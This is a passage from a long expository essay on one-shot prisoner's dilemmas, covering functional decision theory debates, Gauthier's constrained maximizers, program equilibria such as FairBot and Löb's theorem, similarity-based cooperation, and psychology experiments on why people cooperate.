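Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT, the argument from riches, is that people who follow the theory get more of what they want. Schwarz accepts that twins who cooperate fare better than twins who defect, but he still thinks defecting is right and calls FDT's advice "insane". He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. In the discussion of *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, one contributor answers that a trivial calculation shows that the winners in the twin dilemma are those who stay silent. Schwarz had already granted this, but he denies that the average outcomes for kinds of people show which choice is rational for a person who can't influence her twin's choice.

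He also proposes getting agents to cooperate by designing them to care about each other. If a prisoner minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, even an ordinary causal decision theorist would stay silent. This may well explain why evolution produced creatures that cooperate, but it doesn't help players who care only about themselves.

MacAskill suggests judging acts and characters separately, both by causal standards. Defecting can then be the right act even if it is right to be a cooperator. He says it would be right to be a cooperator if, for example, the game will be repeated or others can tell what sort of person you are. None of his reasons applies to Rose if she plays once, unobserved, against a copy that already exists.

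In MacAskill's best-known objection, a player must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated her choice, predicted that she would take the right-hand box, and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand one. It left a note explaining this. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because if her procedure output "left", the simulation would have output "left" too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory could recommend burning to death to save $100 when the player knows exactly what each choice will bring.

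Demski replies that we should judge a policy by how it does across all the ways the situation could have gone, not only the one the player is in. A player whose policy is to take the left-hand box almost never finds a bomb there, and she saves $100. MacAskill thinks this doesn't help a player who is already looking at the bomb.

One can accept his objection and still cooperate with a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two differences between FDT and causal decision theory. A functional decision theorist intervenes on the output of a procedure instead of on an act, and she does not use what she observes to rule out possibilities. The bomb case depends on the second difference, but the twin case depends only on the first, because Rose has not seen what Bill chose.

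Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves and not on which theory she follows. They don't have a formal definition of fairness. Schwarz says that a causal decision theorist would call even Newcomb's problem unfair, since what she gets also depends on what is already in the box. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* uses a more exact standard, comparing how people would fare if one could set their decision theory. Neither side wins outright by this standard. Under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one called personal decision theory, in which people maximize their own estimate of what they would get.

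Recent writing has not settled the dispute. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that FDT is too vague to give real recommendations and that the ones it supposedly gives are implausible. Demski had said earlier that some of the vagueness was deliberate, because the name was meant to cover a family of theories. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating the disputed recommendations as ways of cooperating with one's past self. This fits copies who used to be one person, since Rose would have wanted both players to give if asked before the copying. It fits much less well for two strangers who reason alike, because they share no past self. The same author's wider series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, accepts that the full theory needs metaphysical commitments and argues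 that they are true.

### Partners who follow another theory

If Rose follows FDT and knows that Bill is a causal decision theorist, she keeps her cap, because he will keep his whatever her procedure outputs. She therefore doesn't cooperate unconditionally, and she does as well against him as another causal decision theorist would.

She can do worse if she doesn't know what kind of partner she has. Suppose 90% of a population follow FDT in the same way, 10% are causal decision theorists, and players meet at random without being able to tell who is who. If the shared procedure outputs "give", the functional decision theorists average 1.8. If it outputs "keep", everyone gets 1. So the functional decision theorists give, while the causal ones keep and average 2.8. This doesn't show that the functional decision theorists chose badly, since they would all have got less by keeping. But someone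 who can pass as one of them without sharing their reasoning does better than they do. If at least half the population is causal, the functional decision theorists no longer gain by giving.

It isn't enough for Bill to say that he follows FDT. A reader of *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that anyone could say so to get Rose's cooperation and then defect. As in the symmetry argument, it has to be common knowledge that the players are alike.

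Dai raised a similar doubt soon after proposing his theory. In his example, two people each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Neither AI can see the other's code, and each designer receives whatever her AI earns. Dai did not think it irrational for two people to defect against each other in a single game. If the designers would defect, each should also make her AI defect, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise updateless program. He disliked such exceptions but was unsure how to avoid them. The exception is tempting because the other AI can't see it. By contrast, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) considers programs that can read each other's code before they move.

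## What changes if the players can read each other's dispositions or programs?

If Bill can see how Rose is disposed to choose, or read a program that chooses for her, then her disposition or program can affect what he does. This gives her an ordinary causal reason to be someone others cooperate with. Two selfish players can then get 2 each without treating a choice as evidence of something it doesn't affect. People disagree about whether this bears on the original game, in which the players can't see anything about each other or influence each other.

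### Constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximizer* always does what is best for herself given what she expects others to do, so she defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate, and otherwise defects. She is just as selfish, but she won't take advantage of someone who shares her disposition.

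Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Suppose a proportion *r* of the population are constrained maximizers, and players meet at random. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability *q*, so that she cooperates and he defects. In all other cases both defect. With the standard payoffs:

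- A constrained maximizer expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.
- A straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 2*rq*.

Constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q*. For example, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximizers expect 1.3 and straightforward maximizers 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, the figures are 1.25 and 1.3, so straightforward maximizers do better. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, so constrained maximizers have to be very good at telling the two types apart when there are few of them. If nobody can tell the types apart, *p* equals *q* and straightforward maximizers always do better.

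This calculation compares dispositions, but Rose still has to decide whether to give Bill her cap. If she recognizes him as a constrained maximizer and is sure he will give her his cap, she can get 3 by keeping hers. Gauthier held that she should give it to him anyway, because a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition it is rational to have.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known counterexample to that inference. A robber threatens to harm a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

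Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that someone should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Giving her cap passes this test, because Rose gets 2, whereas she would have got 1 if Bill had seen that she wasn't disposed to give. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made the threat. The new test avoids some of the most embarrassing cases, but a critic can still point out that Rose would get 3 by keeping her cap.

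### Binmore's objection

Binmore calls Gauthier's argument the transparent disposition fallacy, a companion to what he calls the fallacy of the twins. He objects that it requires players to be able to commit themselves to a disposition before the game, and others to be able to see that they have done so, neither of which is part of the prisoner's dilemma. He notes that nobody could play poker if people had these powers.

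He accepts that players who did have them could cooperate. But they would be playing a larger game, in which each chooses a disposition and the other sees it. If recognition is perfect, the payoffs in that game are:

| | Bill is constrained | Bill is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose is constrained** | 2 each | 1 each |
| **Rose is straightforward** | 1 each | 1 each |

Being constrained is never worse here and sometimes better, so there is no dilemma left to solve.

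Gauthier's constrained maximizer deliberates differently, by asking whether the other player is disposed to cooperate with her. She does not rely on a penalty or a device to keep herself from defecting. Gauthier thought a theory of rationality that always recommends the best act of the moment fails by its own standard, because translucent people who follow it miss chances to cooperate that others get. He also considered translucency a realistic assumption, and pointed out that constrained maximizers have good reason to get better at judging people.

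Binmore is right about visibility. A prisoner in a separate cell can't study her accomplice's face, and by Gauthier's formula cooperation stops being worthwhile well before *q* is as large as *p*. Gauthier has a better case on commitment, since people sometimes stick to a principle when nothing forces them to. But his formula assumes that a constrained maximizer will not defect at the last moment, and critics doubt that a rational person could resist doing so.

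### Programs that recognize themselves

According to Howard, Binmore suggested making the question exact by studying players who have their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs, written on their foreheads. Binmore still thought cooperation was irrational, but Howard used the idea to model Rapoport's symmetry argument.

In Howard's imaginary tournament, the players are computer programs, and each receives the text of its opponent's program before it moves. A program could run its opponent's program to find out what it will do, but if both do this, neither finishes. Howard's program, MIRROR, only checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own, and cooperates if it is and defects otherwise. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play all the others once, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, each copy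 of MIRROR scores 13 and each defector scores 9.

A program can't recognize itself by storing a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard avoids this by writing the program as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. When it runs, the program checks whether the opponent's text starts with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks.

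Suppose Rose and Bill each write a program to play for them, and both submit MIRROR. If Bill submitted any other program, Rose's would defect and he would get at most 1 instead of 2. The same is true for Rose, so neither can gain by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a *program equilibrium* in 2004. The pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, although the moves the programs make are not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

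Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than she could guarantee herself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). For example, Rose's program could always cooperate with Bill's while his cooperates two-thirds of the time, which gives her about 1.33 and him about 2.33. Two programs that always defect are also still an equilibrium, so being able to read each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

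MIRROR is also fragile. Adding a few spaces to one line creates a program that recognizes its own copies but not the original, so the two defect against each other. Howard foresaw a population of nearly identical types that cooperate only among themselves, and said this is "scarcely unknown in the real world". He suggested comparing only the parts of the programs that deal with the prisoner's dilemma, but if two programmers wrote that part differently, their programs would still defect and get 1 each.

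Howard adds that the programs needn't be alike to cooperate. One could write two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. This differs from the symmetry argument, in which Rose expects Bill to match her because they reason alike. MIRROR cooperates with its copy because it is programmed to, whereas two copies of a program that always defects are just as alike but defect against each other.

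### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Rose should care about what Bill's program will do, not how he wrote it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs start from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. FairBot can use these axioms to reason about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

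FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because it easily finds a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. It finds no such proof for DefectBot, which always defects, so it defects too. More generally, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This case is much harder to work out, since each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, and both searches therefore seem bound to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting a version of the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

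Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S itself. So it can prove that conditional only for statements it can prove, even though mathematicians trust its proofs. If it could prove the conditional for every statement, it could also prove false ones, such as 6288 + 1048 = 7337.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be the statement in question, and let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true".

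1. If L has a proof, then Peano arithmetic can also prove that L has a proof. Putting the two together gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, Peano arithmetic can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. So it can prove that if L has a proof, P is true.
3. But that is just what L states, so Peano arithmetic has now proved L.
4. It can therefore prove that L has a proof, and P follows.

To apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, let A be the statement that Rose's FairBot cooperates with Bill's, and B the statement that Bill's cooperates with Rose's.

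1. If A has a proof, Bill's FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. So if "A and B" has a proof, A and B are both true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, because it follows from how the programs work.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B". Both FairBots find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

The argument still holds when the two programs have different text. Barasz and colleagues point out that the FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

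Two FairBots can't both defect, though that also looked like a consistent result, because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate and defects if it doesn't. Suppose a program does the reverse, cooperating unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same use of Löb's theorem, two copies of this program both defect, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that when the two programs meet, FairBot defects and the other cooperates. They must make opposite moves because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

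### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things: that its opponent will cooperate with it, and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the extra test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, and so does PrudentBot itself. Each program gets the following payoffs:

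| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRROR** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For its second test, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove this on its own. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that any statement has no proof would also prove the system consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

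Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer readers who may think that FairBot treats CooperateBot more decently. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, which will infect other people. The virus could mutate and put the person in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the person does. This can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the person should infect friends to repay it.

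No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot searches through proofs of every length, which no real computer could do. Critch's version looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds nothing. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, two of these programs defect against each other. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. The result extends to any two programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate.

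No one knows how large *k* must be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit figure as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check the proof that two length-limited FairBots cooperate, but the check doesn't give a figure either.

They also found that PrudentBot may not cooperate when its proof search is limited in length. A length-limited PrudentBot has to prove, in at most *k* characters, that FairBot's search for a proof of up to *k* characters will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it doesn't, the limited PrudentBot defects against FairBot and against its own copies. So for programs that could actually run, mathematicians have proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, but not that PrudentBot does.

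### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that uses simulation instead of proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies its response.

When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. But each program in the chain cooperates with probability ε without running anything, so the chain ends, after 20 programs on average if ε is 0.05. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so two such programs always cooperate, however small ε is. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

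However, the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. When ε is 0.05, it averages 0.95 against DefectBot instead of 1, and DefectBot averages 1.1. Bill still does better by cooperating, which gets him 2. With the standard payoffs, two of these programs form an equilibrium whenever ε is below 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other.

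Simulation is harder with more than two players. If each of three programs runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.05, the average is 1.9, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, so that all the simulations stop at the same depth.

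In practice, reading an opponent's code has been difficult. In a 2013 tournament held by members of the site LessWrong, programs received each other's code before playing. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models have made such analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs.

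### Seeing only how different the players are

Few players will ever see each other's complete code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study players who see much less. Each player submits a policy, and each policy sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are.

The simplest policies cooperate if the number is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise. Suppose the number is the difference between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each policy and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If Rose's threshold is 1/2 and Bill's is 3/4, the difference is 1/4. Rose's policy then cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, and Bill's if its error is at most 1/2.

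If both thresholds are 1, the number never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate. Suppose Bill lowers his threshold by 0.1 to defect slightly more often. The number each policy receives rises by 0.1. Rose's policy now cooperates 90% of the time, and Bill's only 80%, because its threshold is also lower. Bill gains 0.2 by cooperating less, but he loses 0.2 because Rose cooperates 10 percentage points less often and her cooperation is worth 2 to him. His net gain is zero, so the original pair of policies is an equilibrium. If her cooperation were worth 3, he would lose 0.1 overall.

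For every 2 percentage points that Bill's probability of cooperating falls, Rose's falls by 1. This ratio of 1/2 equals the dependence gap at which an evidential decision theorist is indifferent with these payoffs. But the link here is causal, because Bill's threshold changes the number that Rose's policy takes as input.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with errors of this kind and cooperation worth at least 2, two threshold policies are in equilibrium in exactly two cases. In the first, both thresholds are zero or lower, and both players always defect. In the second, the thresholds are equal and lie between zero and the largest possible error. If the error follows a bell curve and cooperation is worth exactly 2, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the most likely error. Players using two such policies cooperate at most half the time, so each gets at most 1.5.

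Under some measures of difference, the single number can support every outcome that full access to the code can, including the lopsided ones. More natural measures give fairer results. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the measure treats both players alike, rates copies as most similar and meets one further condition, then any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Their result applies to symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, such as the one with the caps.

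They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which a move can be anywhere between full cooperation and full defection. Full mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and full mutual defection −5. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, the networks ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26.

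In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well both against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to defect as it grew. When the networks then adjusted to each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage and somewhat less after the second. So cooperation based on similarity can survive when each network is trained only toward its own best response, but in these experiments it didn't emerge without the first stage of training. Researchers have since given similarity scores to language models too.

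Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial information, by varying how much each of eight programs, including FairBot, could tell about which program it was facing. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing one they would cooperate with, the outcome changed abruptly as information increased. In one set of simulations, every population ended in mutual defection when a signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but in full cooperation when it removed 48%. The exact figures depend on the eight programs chosen, but the result, like Gauthier's formula, shows that players can cooperate without perfect recognition.

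### Choosing a program and choosing a move

The people in these games choose a program or a disposition, and their choice can affect how the other side plays. If Bill's program reads Rose's and cooperates because of what it finds, Rose has caused it to cooperate. A causal decision theorist who expected Bill to submit FairBot could therefore submit FairBot too, for the same reason that she would bind herself before someone copied her. Oesterheld and colleagues take the point of view of the people who submit policies because it avoids the philosophical problems that arise for whoever makes the move.

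Howard connects this to Newcomb's problem with an example. Suppose Bill's program runs on a computer so fast that it can always work out what Rose's program will do, and then does the same. Rose's program is in the position of Newcomb's chooser. But Rose herself has an easy decision while writing it. Her program will determine what Bill's does, so she should write one that cooperates.

None of this helps two prisoners who can't see each other's dispositions or programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap her program for one that moves differently but looks the same to her opponent, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game. Their result covers players who each settle on one program, not those who pick one at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is mutual defection. This makes precise Binmore's complaint that Gauthier had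 added transparency to the game. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* similarly suggests that defection in a single game may be due as much to what the players can see as to the players themselves.

Critch thinks the results do challenge causal decision theory. He imagines two FairBots on separate computers that print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so by causal reasoning each FairBot would do better to print "defect". Yet one FairBot logically cannot defect while the other cooperates. Critch concludes that a program whose code is open to others can't treat its decision as independent of theirs.

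This repeats the argument about exact copies, and a causal decision theorist can give the same answer. She agrees that the two outputs will match, but says the other program cooperated because of code that the author had already written. By the time FairBot prints anything, no one has a choice left to make. Critch's example will convince people who already think Rose should cooperate with her copy, but it gives those who think she should defect no new reason to change their minds.

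Barasz and colleagues are more cautious. They consider whether their theorems imply that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet", because real players have no perfectly reliable way to exchange code and the proofs might take far too long to find. They do think the theorems support some of Hofstadter's intuitions about superrationality. Two players can both cooperate even if each first waits to be sure that the other will, so such reasoning need not be circular.

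But FairBot is not a superrational player, because it doesn't compare what it would get if everyone cooperated with what it would get if everyone defected, as Hofstadter's players do. Its code doesn't use payoffs, so it would cooperate with its copy even in a game where mutual cooperation was the worst outcome for both. Its programmer weighs the payoffs while her choice of program can still affect what the other program does.

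## Do people cooperate because they expect others to choose as they do?

Some people probably cooperate because they expect others to choose as they do, although much of the evidence also fits other explanations. *Evidential Equilibria* (Al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) reviews studies in which about half of players cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In one study, 37% of students and 56% of prison inmates cooperated. These players may care about the other person, want to return a favor they expect, or misunderstand the game. The best evidence that some players cooperate for a different reason comes from an experiment in which players sometimes knew the other's move before choosing.

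### When players know the other's move

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported the experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Al-Nowaihi and Dhami give the results as rates of defection, which correspond to these rates of cooperation:

| What the player knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% |

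Players cooperated most when they did not know the other player's choice, and learning that the other had cooperated made them less than half as likely to cooperate. A player who returns favors should instead be most willing to cooperate when she knows that the other has done so, and a player who cares enough about the other's winnings should cooperate in all three cases.

Shafir and Tversky suggested that people who don't know the other's move act as if their own choice could influence it, even though they don't really believe this. They called it *quasi-magical thinking*. A player who hopes the other will cooperate therefore cooperates herself. Once she knows what the other did, she has nothing left to influence, so she takes the higher payoff. Shafir and Tversky interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem in a similar way.

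They also thought that people often fail to work through each possibility when they are uncertain. A player who asked herself what she would do if the other player had cooperated, and then if he had defected, might notice that she would defect either way. Failing to ask these questions could explain why players overlook the argument for defecting, but it doesn't explain why they then cooperate.

The results seem to conflict with the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If someone would make the same choice whether or not an event had happened, she should also make it when she doesn't know whether it happened. But Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, warn against drawing this conclusion from averages alone. Suppose half the players cooperate unless they know that the other defected, and half cooperate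 unless they know that the other cooperated. Then 50% cooperate when they know the other's choice, whichever it was, and 100% cooperate when they don't, though every player obeys the principle.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a stricter test. Anyone who obeys the principle and cooperates without knowing the other's move must also cooperate in at least one of the two cases where the move is known. The cooperation rate in the unknown case therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates in the known cases. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment that sum is 19%, but the rate in the unknown case was 37%, so at least 18% of the choices broke the principle.

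Al-Nowaihi and Dhami list four later studies that replicated and extended the result. Each of these needs to pass the stricter test too, because a high average when the other player's move is unknown isn't enough. Some psychologists, including Busemeyer and Pothos in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner’s Dilemma*, have modeled these choices with the mathematics of quantum theory. They did so partly because the averages seemed to violate ordinary probability. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens show that the averages don't violate it, since telling a player the other's move puts her in a new situation, and the laws of probability don't require her to behave the same way in both situations.

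### Choosing an act because it is a good sign

People also choose acts for what they indicate even when there is no other player. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. They told some that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a strong heart and a long life, and told the others that tolerating it for less time was. The students' times tended to change in the direction they had been told was a good sign, though keeping an arm in cold water doesn't strengthen the heart. Most of them denied having tried to change their times.

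In a second experiment, students read about an imaginary election. Those told that turnout among the parties' supporters would decide the result were more willing to vote than those told that voters without a party would decide it. In the first case, but not the second, a student's own decision to vote was a sign that her side would win.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami take another example from Quattrone and Tversky. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, but many worked hard and lived piously, which they could take as a sign that they would be saved. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami give a Calvinist the standard payoffs: 3 for being saved without doing good works, 2 for being saved and doing them, 1 for neither, and 0 for doing good works without being saved. Idleness dominates, but someone who takes good works as a sure sign of salvation expects 2 from doing them and 1 from being idle.

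In the cold-water experiment, a student can keep her arm in the water a little longer without admitting to herself that she is doing it on purpose. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue that people deceive themselves in this way only when the situation is vague enough for them to treat their own act as something they merely observe. They tested this in four experiments using a dot-tracking task. If they are right, the cold-water result may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player deliberately picks one of two options.

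### Social projection

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Melissa Acevedo explain cooperation by *social projection*, the tendency to expect others to think and act as one does. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* summarizes the theory, in which a player uses her own choice to predict the other player's and then picks the option that is best for her. She doesn't have to be kind or believe that she can influence anyone to cooperate.

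Players tend to expect others to choose as they do. In research by Krueger, cited by Al-Nowaihi and Dhami, cooperators thought that others would cooperate with a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, and defectors thought that others would defect with a similar probability. If one player held both sets of beliefs, depending on which choice she was considering, her dependence gap would be between 0.2 and 0.4. That is too small to justify cooperating in the game with the caps, which requires a gap of more than 0.5. A gap of 0.4 would justify cooperating only if the other player's cooperation were worth more than 2.5 times what one gives up by cooperating. But these figures compare different people, and an individual's gap could be larger or smaller.

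In the third experiment of *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who projected their own attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate. Other work by Acevedo and Krueger indicates that people project onto human opponents but not onto nonhuman ones. This counts against the idea that cooperators are simply confused about the payoffs, since they would be just as confused against a machine. It doesn't rule out kindness as the reason people cooperate, because few people feel generous toward a machine.

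Projection also seems to be automatic. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami report that keeping people's minds busy with another task doesn't reduce it, and that stopping takes effort. So people who project are probably not doing anything like Jeffrey's calculation.

Choices and expectations could also match because the choice comes first. Someone may cooperate for an unrelated reason and then conclude that others will do the same, perhaps because her choice now seems normal to her. People expect others to choose as they do even when that expectation gives them no reason for their choice. In the *volunteer's dilemma*, one person has to bear a cost to provide something that benefits everyone, so a player should volunteer only if she expects that nobody else will. Yet Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that volunteers were more likely to expect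 others to volunteer too.

The same doubt applies to a survey of American voters that Al-Nowaihi and Dhami use as evidence. In 1980, 87% of Democratic voters expected Jimmy Carter to win the presidency, and 80% of Republican voters expected Ronald Reagan to win. These expectations could be wishful thinking. The survey also compares supporters of different candidates, not voters with non-voters, so it can't show that anyone votes because they expect others like them to vote.

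### Fischer's similarity threshold

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has a more exact theory, called *subjective expected relative similarity*. In this theory, a player estimates the probability that the other will make the same choice as she does, and cooperates if that probability is above a threshold set by the payoffs. Jeffrey's formula gives the same threshold when a match is equally likely whether she cooperates or defects. The theory therefore predicts that people will cooperate more when they feel more alike or when the payoffs lower the threshold.

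In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) tested both predictions on 504 participants, each of whom played one of eight games once. Pairs of strangers first sat side by side, looked at twelve sequences of symbols, and guessed whether each recorded a basketball player's hits and misses or coin tosses. They could see each other's answers only for the last six. They then went to separate cubicles and made their choices in the game. Before learning the outcome, each rated how closely the other's thinking resembled their own.

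Two of the games were prisoner's dilemmas, which 140 people played. The temptation was 20, the reward 16 and the sucker's payoff 1 in both, but the punishment was 4 in one and 12 in the other. Cooperating therefore required a 61% chance of a match in one game and an 83% chance in the other. In the game with the lower threshold, 73.6% cooperated, compared with 43.5% in the other. Across both games, 64.5% of those who rated their partner in the upper half of the scale cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those who gave a lower rating. Results were similar in the other six games.

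The effect of the threshold is large, but other theories predict it too. When the punishment payoff rises from 4 to 12, a player gains 11 instead of 3 by defecting against a defector. Anyone who fears that the other player will defect then has a much stronger reason to defect, whether or not she thinks the two of them are alike.

The effect of likeness is smaller and only just significant (*p* = 0.048). Because participants rated their partners after choosing, cooperators may have rated them as more similar to justify their choice. But the ratings rose with the number of guesses on which the pair had agreed (a correlation of 0.37), so they weren't arbitrary. Fischer and Savranevski also split the ratings at the middle of the scale instead of checking whether each person cooperated when her estimate was above the threshold for her game. So they confirmed that likeness and payoffs both matter,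 but not that people compare the two as the theory says.

Earlier studies that Fischer and Savranevski cite are less open to the reverse explanation, because players saw signs of similarity, such as shared personality traits or nationality, before they chose. These signs increased cooperation, but people may also be kinder to those who resemble them. *Similarity predicts cross-national social preferences* argues that people use similarity as a cue for how much to care about someone, partly because it can be a sign of kinship. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling players that a similar partner had already cooperated. Players who cared about the partner would still have a reason to cooperate, but those who were relying on the partner to match their choice would not.

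### Reciprocity and misunderstanding

Payoffs strongly affect cooperation even when players are told nothing about how similar they are. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the reward for mutual cooperation. Each participant played once, and cooperation increased from 23% to 60% as the reward rose. Fischer's theory predicts this, because a higher reward lowers his threshold. But participants' forecasts of how many others would cooperate also rose, and were close to the true rates. Many may therefore have cooperated because they expected others to and wanted to reciprocate.

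Reciprocity alone can't explain Shafir and Tversky's results, because most of their players defected when they knew the other player had cooperated. Reciprocity may still have influenced some players, since 16% cooperated with a known cooperator and only 3% with a known defector.

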